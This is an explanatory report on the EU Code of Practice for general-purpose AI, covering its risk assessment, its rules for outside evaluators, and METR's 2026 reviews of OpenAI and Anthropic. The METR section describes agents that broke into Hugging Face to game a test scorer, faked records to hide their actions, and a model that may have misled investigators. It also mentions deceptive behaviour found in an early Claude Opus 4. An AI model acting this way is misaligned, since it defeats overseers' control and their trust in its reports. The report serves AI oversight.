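- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to rights.

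The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so providers cannot yet rely on them to cover discrimination in recruitment. But it also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026 according to the European Commission. The argument that other laws already cover the risk is therefore much stronger for those images than it was in March 2025. As a general argument, it is too broad. It would also exclude making biological weapons and breaking into computers, which were already crimes, and nobody suggested leaving them out for that reason.

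CDT also disputed the assumption that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also show more prejudice against its speakers. This is evidence that greater capability can make discrimination worse, though it does not show an effect on the scale of the EU market.

Academic researchers use the term "systemic risk" more broadly than the Code does. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) analysed 86 papers, selected from 1,781 documents, and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including structural discrimination and environmental harm. But it treated systemic risks as large-scale threats to societies or economies and did not apply the Act's capability condition, so its findings don't establish which risks Article 55 covers. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards propose broader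 assessments that expressly include collective harms, and better coordination between EU laws.

On balance, the drafters' best argument rested on the wording of the definition. Their practical arguments do not explain why they kept manipulation on the compulsory list but removed discrimination.

### The final Code, step by step

The final text kept the third draft's four compulsory risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, define them as follows:

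- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to design, acquire or use.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

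Before releasing a model, a signatory must go through four stages.

To identify risks, the provider automatically includes the four named risks, then lists other possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment. A risk stays on the list only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The provider also considers how fast the harm could happen, whether it is reversible, and whether it grows with the model's capabilities or reach. For each remaining risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

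**Analysis.** The provider gathers outside evidence, such as research and records of past incidents, and tests the model. The provider then works out how the model could lead to the harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". The provider continues monitoring after release.

The provider decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It usually does this with risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For risks other than the four named risks, the provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

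The provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the process.

This gives rights somewhat more weight than the third draft did, because every signatory must now search for such risks and describe the search in its report to the AI Office. But the capability condition remains, and the provider still applies it. The provider also sets its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, although it must justify these choices to the AI Office.

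### A biological weapon and an election

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is one of the four risks the Code names, so the provider does not have to decide whether it counts. The scenario might involve a person with little laboratory training who asks the model why a culture keeps failing. To test this, the provider could ask two groups of volunteers to plan a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, giving one group the model and the other only the internet. The Code calls such experiments "human uplift studies".

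The provider might have set three tiers: the model is no more useful than a textbook, it saves a trained biologist a lot of time, or it enables a beginner to succeed. If the model reaches the middle tier, the provider could add filters that block dangerous answers, have testers try to get around them, and assess the risk again. Estimating the chance of an actual attack would still be difficult, but the provider would know what it was trying to prevent and could measure whether the model made an attack easier.

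Suppose someone uses the model to run thousands of fake accounts in the month before an election. The accounts talk privately with voters and fit each argument to the person's fears. This is harmful manipulation, another of the named risks, so the provider has to assess it.

The two cases differ when the provider writes its scenarios. A campaign that openly uses the model to draft honest leaflets is also persuading people on a large scale, which is ordinary politics, so the provider has to decide where persuasion becomes distortion. There is no comparable difficulty with a weapon. Signatories were still working on this in 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce on the Code discussed how to define realistic scenarios involving chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI-generated content.

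The gap widens when the provider estimates the risk. Suppose an experiment finds that two in every 100 people change their vote after a long conversation with the model, and that half of them change back before polling day. In a country with 10 million voters, if 5% have such conversations, the model changes 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 5,000 votes. The figure is 1,000 if 1% have them and 30,000 if 30% do. The result depends mostly on how many voters the accounts reach, which tests of the model cannot measure. The estimate also leaves out rival campaigns that use the same methods.

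The provider must nevertheless set a measurable tier, because the Code does not allow looser criteria for the four named risks. It will probably choose something it can test, such as whether the model persuades people better than a skilled human does. That test is useful, but a model could stay below the tier and still change thousands of votes cheaply. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that the second draft gave providers significant discretion in deciding whether the bar for election manipulation had been reached. The final Code leaves them much the same discretion.

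Providers may drop some threats to an election at the risk-identification stage. If a model tells Romanian speakers the wrong date for the vote, many could miss it. But nobody has manipulated them, so this is not one of the named risks. Weaker models make the same kind of mistake, perhaps more often, so a provider that reads the capability condition strictly could decide not to assess the risk further.

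### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the code's first signatories. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

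Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, as the European Commission explains.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that part, but considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. It has therefore committed itself to assessing the four named risks, and must find other ways to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

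The list has since shrunk. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, with xAI listed separately. Meta was still absent, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. At least one small company, Accexible, was on the list in April but was gone by August, and the Commission's page gives no reason. The total matters less than it might seem, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few signatories with the most advanced models.

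### Have providers assessed risks to rights or democracy?

Published reports contain some assessments of political persuasion. OpenAI carried one out before the Code existed, for its August 2024 report on GPT-4o. It compared the model's articles and chatbots with professional writers' articles on political topics. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks and planned to address it through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse instead.

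Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro two months later, Google included tests for manipulation and concluded that the model had not reached the framework's critical level.

Anthropic's reports on its late-2025 models included tests of social bias and political even-handedness, so the company measured behaviour that affects rights and democracy. But it did not set a level of bias at which it would withhold a model. The Code requires companies to set such levels for the four named risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also concentrates on those four risks and includes a search for other risks.

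Providers may have assessed more risks than their publications show. Under the Code, signatories send the full risk report to the AI Office but must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary. CDT criticised the same approach in the third draft because it made non-disclosure the default, whereas the second draft had encouraged publication with redactions. If a provider considers discrimination and decides that this risk fails the capability test, the AI Office should be able to see the provider's reasoning, but the public may never learn that the risk was considered.

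## Outside evaluation of models under the EU Code of Practice

Besides running their own tests, signatories to the Code's safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test a model before release for each systemic risk they identify, with two exceptions. The news site The Decoder reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" and suggested the AI Office as one possible tester. Under the final chapter, the provider has to find the evaluators.

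### When a provider needs an outside evaluator

The duty to use outside evaluators is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. Evaluators use the same kinds of tests as the provider's own staff, such as sets of questions, attempts to get around safeguards, and experiments with volunteers. The provider still decides whether to release the model, but must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced its decision.

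A provider can skip outside testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, except for minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, the provider must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially riskier.

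Suppose a provider releases a large model after a full assessment, and later releases a smaller one. If the smaller model scores lower in biology and nothing else about it raises the risk, the provider does not need outside tests for biological weapons. But if the smaller model can run a computer unattended for hours, which the large model could not, new kinds of cyberattack become possible, so the provider still needs outside evaluators for cyber offence.

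The reference model does not need to have had outside testing. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 qualifies if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model qualifies once its provider has completed the full assessment and sent its report to the AI Office, even if that model was also exempt from outside testing. Under this wording, a provider could release a series of slightly better models, compare each with the one before, and go a long time without outside testing. However, it would have to justify every comparison to the AI Office and allow a safety margin for measurement error.

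The other exception applies when a provider fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain to the AI Office why the exception applies.

The exception for providers that cannot find qualified evaluators is reasonable for a new risk that only a few people know how to test. But the search could also fail because qualified evaluators refused the provider's terms, such as a ban on publishing anything. The wording does not distinguish between these cases, so the AI Office would have to ask what terms the provider offered.

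### Who counts as qualified and independent

Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience of testing models and suitable information security. If they need commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The chapter suggests some signs that a testing team has the right expertise: a relevant doctorate, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field.

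The chapter's glossary defines "independent external" as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its associated companies. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, supported by contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. The definition does not expressly forbid payment, and the chapter sets no threshold for how much of an evaluator's income can come from a provider. A laboratory that earns 2% of its income from a provider could probably qualify, while one that earns 80% would have difficulty.

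The AI Office is working on a more precise test of who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 at which the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October but said its views might change. The requirements will not apply to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop.

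### What evaluators can see

The chapter requires providers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. What counts as adequate depends on the risk and the test, so two evaluators of the same model may get quite different access and information.

| Level of access | What the evaluator can use | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model, with its safeguards | Finding failures that ordinary users could encounter |
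| Extended test access | The model before release, its written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards | Measuring what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards |
| Internal access | The model's internal calculations and relevant training data | Looking for hidden abilities, or signs that the model recognises a test |
| Embedded access | Internal models, systems, documents and staff, over an extended period | Checking how the company uses and monitors its models |

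In a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, for example, an evaluator with access only to the public interface may see only refusals. The model may be unable to give useful answers about pathogens, or its safeguards may be blocking them. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. They can then find out how much work it takes to get the same answers from the version with safeguards.

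The chapter provides for both extended test access and internal access "as appropriate". Internal access can include activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), gradients (measures of how its output would change if its weights changed) and logits (its raw scores for each possible next token). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research finding that testing only a model's outputs misses risks, and says that interpreting a model's behaviour reliably may require deeper access. This is a good reason to doubt that an evaluator with an ordinary account could carry out the tests in Appendix 3.5 properly.

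The chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. In that time, evaluators have to design or adapt the test, fix errors, run it and analyse the results. That may be enough for an existing test, but an experiment with volunteers could easily take longer.

System cards, the reports developers publish about new models, describe some of the access outside testers have received. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and judged that further training had largely fixed the problem. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR the model's written reasoning and some background information, which ordinary users did not get, but OpenAI's legal and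 communications staff had to approve METR's report.

Embedded access is newer, and the chapter does not require it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included a developer's live internal systems, and it dates the first embedded assessment to a METR pilot in March 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November 2026 with Apollo, METR, the research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

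The pilots are limited in length and scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will examine whether models try to undermine attempts to control them, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

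Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. The pilots still allow some work that testing a finished model does not, such as watching for problems during training.

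The AI Office plans to hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what evaluators should see, how to settle disputes over scope, and on what grounds a provider could redact a report or delay its publication.

### Protection and publication

Under Measure 3.5, outside evaluation continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their criteria for assessing applications.

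The measure also protects these evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how researchers who test models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour". Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, whether by legal means, such as suing them, or technical ones, such as closing their accounts.

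To keep this protection, an evaluator must not intentionally disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use its findings as a threat. It must also follow the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

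These protections appear in the measure on access after release, so a researcher who used an ordinary account without applying to the provider may not have them. They also do not prevent a company from choosing a different evaluator next time, which may discourage unwelcome findings, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes.

Evaluators who test a model before release have less certain rights to publish. A provider that has signed the Code must include any available reports from these evaluators in its own report to the AI Office, while respecting confidentiality obligations and leaving the evaluators in control of publication. If the contract forbids an evaluator to share its report, the Office might see only the provider's account of the findings. The Office should still get the results, because the provider must report all test results relevant to the risks. The provider must also explain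 why it chose the evaluator and describe the access it gave, or have the evaluator send the description of access directly to the Office.

The public may see much less. A signatory that has to publish a summary of its report need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The chapter does not require the summary to name the evaluators or describe their access.

### Risk assurance inside the company

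The Code also requires internal checks, which are easy to confuse with outside evaluation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a report on how to interpret these rules, lists four responsibilities that every signatory must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report focuses on how to divide them because, it argues, this part of the rules most needs clarification. It includes a checklist for providers.

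The chapter describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management. Senior managers, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates. A chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors their risk management. A head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

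Suppose the head of research wants to release a model with a weak filter against questions about pathogens. The risk officer should challenge the decision. The internal auditor should check whether the company followed its own procedure, including whether anyone considered the risk officer's objection. An outside evaluator would try to get dangerous answers past the filter. The auditor might find that the decision was fully documented even though the model is unsafe. The evaluator might discover that the filter fails but not know that the risk officer had warned about it.

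Internal auditors can usually see more of the company than an outside evaluator can, and they can follow a problem for years. But they are employees who report to the company's board. The chapter calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate", so signatories do not automatically need an external audit of their risk management. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

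### The parts of independence

A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. The table below separates independence into five parts and scores three imagined reviewers on each. A score of 2 means the provider has no say, 1 means it has some say, and 0 means it decides.

The contractor is a company the provider hires under a confidentiality agreement. The government institute tests models under a voluntary agreement with the provider. The university team buys an ordinary account and uses the public interface.

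| | Paid contractor | Government institute | University team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | 0: the provider | 1: the institute offers, the provider may refuse | 2: the team itself |
| Who pays? | 0: the provider | 2: the government | 2: the university |
| Who sets the scope? | 1: both, in the contract | 1: both, in the agreement | 2: the team |
| Who controls access? | 0: the provider | 1: both, but the provider can end the agreement | 0: the provider |
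| Who may publish? | 0: the provider must approve | 1: the institute, after checks for confidential information | 2: the team |
| **Total out of 10** | **1** | **6** | **8** |

The university team scores highest but has the least access. It could show that the chatbot gives Romanian voters the wrong election date, but not whether a version without safeguards could help someone make a weapon. The contractor scores only 1 but might have the deepest access. The five parts also differ in importance. For example, the public gains little from a reviewer's freedom to set its own questions if the provider can block publication.

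The university team would also struggle to meet the requirements for testing before release, because the public interface offers only a model already on the market. Whether the contractor qualifies depends on how much it relies on the provider's money and whether its contract leaves it free to reach its own conclusions. The institute has the best claim to be both independent and well informed, but a government may have political reasons to favour a national company or avoid a dispute with a foreign one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

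A better contract would make the contractor more independent without reducing its access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, set out possible terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and funding that continues if those findings are unwelcome. Companies could redact only limited kinds of information, and only for a limited time. Evaluators would have the same access as senior staff who do similar work. These terms would plausibly raise the contractor's scores for payment, access and publication from 0 to 1 each, for a total of 4, although the provider would still choose the contractor.

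The table omits personal and commercial ties, which also matter. The Forum's own standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether evaluators "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses people who have recently left a company or are discussing a job there. One evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in such discussions, but the answer to the question was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

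Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although it requires the evaluator to disclose any stake the competitor holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the investment does not prove bias, but a reader of Goodfire's findings on OpenAI would want to know about the investment. These cases support a longer look-back period and wider disclosure, though they do not show that any evaluator changed a finding.

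### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that there are enough qualified evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the small number of assessors may limit how well the Code's requirement works in practice. If ten providers each released two models a year that needed outside tests for all four named risks, they would need 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 evaluations a year. Shared equally among the 20 organisations the AI Office selected for its July workshop, that would be four evaluations each, or about 16 weeks of testing a year at the chapter's usual minimum. The load on some evaluators could be heavier, because the organisations do not all cover every risk and the Office could select participants for their policy work as well as their testing.

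Evaluators, like auditors, gain experience by doing the work, so the shortage of evaluators is a better argument for phasing in a requirement than for dropping it. The Code's exception comes close to phasing it in, since it will excuse fewer providers as the field grows. But if the AI Office readily accepts a failed search for an evaluator as grounds for the exception, providers would have less reason to pay for evaluations, which could slow the field's growth.

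Security is a stronger argument against the deepest access. Each additional person with access to unreleased weights is someone a thief could bribe or hack, and a stolen model has none of the company's filters. But evaluators rarely need their own copy of the weights, because they can run tests on the provider's machines, even when they need activations or gradients. The chapter requires security protocols for evaluators and background checks on contractors who might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights. On-site work, as in the OpenAI pilots, reduces the risk further, although it makes evaluators more dependent on the company's equipment and goodwill.

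Companies may also worry about delay. Twenty business days is a long time when competitors release new models every few months, and developers often change a model until shortly before its release. However, outside testing can run alongside the provider's own tests, and similarly safe models do not need it. Evaluators who test early may examine a version that differs from the final one, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4. Providers can reduce this problem by giving evaluators a near-final version for a short second round. A schedule with no room for delay also makes it hard for the company to fix any serious problems the evaluators find.

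The remaining objection is that an evaluator may learn confidential methods, such as how a company filters its data or trains a model to refuse requests, and may later work for a competitor. This risk to trade secrets is real, and the duty of confidentiality in Appendix 3.5 is a sensible response. Evaluators also need confidentiality, because a provider that could study their questions could train the model to pass the test. The chapter therefore forbids providers to store or analyse the tests' inputs and outputs without permission.

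A provider can protect its methods without keeping evaluation results secret. An evaluator could report that a filter failed in 12 of 100 attempts without explaining how it works or how to get around it. A provider that wants to suppress that figure is protecting its reputation, and may be withholding something its customers need to know. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot get a passing result by withholding information. The AI Office's January workshop may take up the related idea that a report should state what the provider removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

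## METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The nonprofit METR reviewed OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside in 2026. In August it reported on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in November it reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had no legal power to enter either company, so both reviews depended on what the companies agreed to show it and let it publish.

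### METR's funding and terms

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Donors provide most of its income. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from the EU's AI Office, which it advises on how to assess loss-of-control risks.

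AI companies give METR free credits for running their models, and METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for reviews. It could lose these credits if it fell out with a company, although losing access would be a greater concern.

In both 2026 reviews, the company could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could tell readers whether the redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions. To protect companies' secrets, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

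METR has criticised companies that it relies on for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic still gave METR access again three months later. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the fear that reviewers who want to be invited back will always be lenient.

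### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI and METR agreed on an outside investigation on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits, mainly to have AI models search the data.

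OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was fair, although the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

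OpenAI gave METR the messages agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, along with transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered METR's questions in some depth. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for any further data.

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts because they contained signs of the intrusion, so they could not show how many agents used the board without joining the attack. METR pointed out the limits of its data in two drafts, and OpenAI invited it back each time. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected only because the agents had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300 after allowing for overlap.

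METR then checked whether its set of transcripts was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR had published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. A review done only before release would not cover the internal model, which played a much larger part in the attack.

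METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included that check. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

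The finding about motive is less certain than the count of agents on the board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to state clearly that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR warned that its account might therefore be too charitable, and it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it.

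There were other things that METR could not check:

- It could not question or test the internal model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either.
- It could not be certain that the messages were complete. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control of the system to delete or edit some. METR thought that unlikely.
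- About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. Those that METR found were small and obvious, but it might have missed subtler ones.
- OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not see it before publication and did not confirm its claims.

The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, how the behaviour arose in training, and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems. In July METR had described a full investigation, which according to The Decoder would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs if possible and assess whether the company's countermeasures addressed the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. In six days METR established much of what the agents had done, but a regulator deciding whether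 OpenAI could safely continue would also need to know whether the fixes worked.

OpenAI's redactions were fairly limited. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 word for word, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

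METR also disclosed that it had worried companies might stop inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the problem. But a reviewer that refuses payment can clearly still face other pressures.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) linked them to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

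In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

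OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called these a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak could have been doing the job as Korbak understood it while sharing something that OpenAI considered off limits. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what information METR received and whether OpenAI had authorised staff to share it, and neither side's public statements settle this.

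The dispute matters for outside review whichever account is right. METR depended on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company assembled its data, and those conversations helped it get a better set of transcripts. The three researchers feared that what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. If so, staff may give reviewers shorter and more cautious answers, or refer every question to a lawyer. Clear written rules on what employees may tell a reviewer would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

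The dismissals became public after METR's August report, so they cannot have discouraged anyone from speaking to METR for it. They also did not end METR's work with OpenAI. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. Some or all of the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

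### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR had more time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and accepted free credits but no payment.

Anthropic also gave METR data on its training methods, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

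METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and may not hold for messier work. METR considered it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind the estimate is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings nearly two years' worth of the earlier progress. But METR's result depended on how it did the analysis, as Bot Mutiny reports:

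| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested two reasons the figure was lower when all developers were included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

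A company can also make faster progress by buying more computers or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress has doubled from one unit a year to two, AI assistance would account for roughly 0.8 of the additional unit.

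METR also reviewed Anthropic's account of the acceleration. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

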